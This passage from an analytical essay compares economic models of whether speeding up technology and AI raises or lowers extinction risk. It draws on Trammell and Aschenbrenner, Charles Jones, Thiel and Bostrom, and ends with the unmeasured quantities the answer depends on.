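Here α is positive, so new technology raises the risk unless people respond. Because β is larger than α, people could always lower the risk by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Whether they do enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. Survival is possible if γ is above 1, as economists usually estimate. Otherwise, people keep choosing consumption, risk falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain.

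In the draft's example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the yearly risk today is 0.1 percent. Risk peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The pair chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the example is not a forecast.

Transition risk complicates the result. Suppose the yearly danger from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total transition risk of a given advance by 2^(ζ−1), so the total stays the same if ζ is 1, falls by about 30 percent if ζ is 0.5, and doubles if ζ is 2. The 2025 version (reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026) concludes that when speed makes each advance more dangerous, growth can be too fast, but the safest rate is still above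 zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

A safest rate above zero may still be slower than today's. If ζ is 2 and both risks otherwise stay the same, then

safest speed / present speed = √(yearly state risk / yearly transition risk at the present speed)

If state risk and transition risk are equal, the world is already moving at the safest speed. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year and transition risk is 0.4 percent, the safest speed is half the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest speed "may easily be high", but that depends on the ratio between the two risks, which nobody has measured.

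Critics of earlier drafts questioned whether wealth brings safety. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that countries pursue weapons and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. According to *Summary*, David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The newer model ties risk directly to technology and still produces the curve.

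Another reader in the same discussion asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when debates about AI usually cover 20 to 100. This mismatch is a serious problem for applying the model to AI. If superintelligence is ten years away, growth of 2 percent a year will make people only 22 percent richer by then, which is unlikely to change how much they spend on safety.

### When only AI speeds up

The 2024 draft's main result applies to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology that affects risk moves forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

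yearly risk = A / (1 + t)²

If technology, A, grows in proportion to √(1 + t), the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions sector neutrality, but the counterexample still holds because it depends only on arithmetic.

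AI comes close to this case when it speeds up software while vaccine trials and new laws take as long as before. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible in year 10, protection against it is ready in year 20, and the risk in between is 1 percent a year.

| What speeds up | Danger begins | Protection ready | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| The danger only | Year 5 | Year 20 | 14.0% |
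| Both, twofold | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |

Faster AI lowers this risk only if it brings the protection forward by more years than the danger. So the case for general growth doesn't automatically carry over to AI. It might still hold if AI could build protections quickly, as Bostrom hopes superintelligence would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept that differential technological development may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

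### How much danger is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who models weak links, starts from the assumption that stopping AI would be safe. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises growth to a yearly rate g but brings a yearly chance of extinction, δ, and society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. It should continue for as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < g / δ

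Americans value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in a year. The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point more wealth is no longer worth the risk of extinction. The table assumes growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year.

| γ | Years to run AI | Gain in consumption | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
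| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 14 percent, because consumption beyond a certain point adds almost nothing to people's lives. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, highlights Jones's one important exception, longer life. If AI halved death rates, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

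Slow progress outside software could delay most of AI's rewards while the dangers that need only software remain. At a ratio of six, AI has to raise growth to more than 6 percent a year to justify a 1 percent yearly risk. If factories and other bottlenecks hold growth to 2.5 percent, extra wealth doesn't justify running AI at all. Longer life could still justify the risk, but it depends on biomedicine, another slow field.

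Jones's conclusions are too cautious if the world without AI is also dangerous. They depend, too, on someone being able to switch AI off, which may not be possible when several countries and companies are racing to build it.

### Stagnation as a danger

Thiel worries about stagnation for political reasons. He told Douthat in 2025 that institutions built on the expectation of growth break down without it, and that a middle-class society ends when parents stop expecting their children to do better than they did. He also fears that people frightened of new technology will accept a world government that promises to keep them safe. Aschenbrenner also argues, in *The Risks of Stagnation*, that "it is stagnation that is risky", but his reason is that a stagnant world stays exposed to dangers it has already created.

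Historical evidence partly supports Thiel. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, but that was an economic collapse rather than slow growth. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and is still a peaceful democracy, so slow growth alone doesn't seem to destroy a society, at least not within 30 years.

There is better evidence that stopping one technology has side effects. *Safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which led to more coal. A halt to AI might similarly move development to less careful countries. But Thiel's concern about living standards isn't specific to AI, since cheaper housing and energy would address it too. By his own estimate, AI would add only about one percentage point a year to growth.

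### What the answer depends on

Some of the disagreement is moral. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, so every year of delay is a significant loss. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. Evidence can't settle this moral disagreement, but it could narrow the others.

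| Quantity | Favours faster AI | Favours waiting | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly state risk without AI | 1% | 0.01% | Expert judgment |
| AI's transition risk | Low, or hardly reduced by waiting | High and falling steadily | Expert judgment and tests of current models |
| Effect of speed on transition risk, ζ | 1 or less | Well above 1 | None |
| Time AI saves on protections | More than on dangers | Less than on dangers | Mixed for software, little for vaccines |
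| AI's effect on lifespan | Decades or more | A few years | None yet |

Estimates of state risk differ about tenfold. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 figures for everything except AI add up to about 9 percent over a century, or roughly 0.09 percent a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. More than a third of that was from AI, which leaves less than 0.01 percent a year from everything else. In Binder's model, if safety improves by 5 percent a year, the best wait is about half a century using Ord's figure and about a century using the superforecasters'.

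Researchers can measure how much time AI saves on protections much sooner than they can measure the other quantities. They could record how long AI takes to make a new attack possible and how long defenders take to install protection against it, then check each year whether the gap is growing. Security researchers already do much of this for software flaws, but nobody keeps a comparable record for biological threats.
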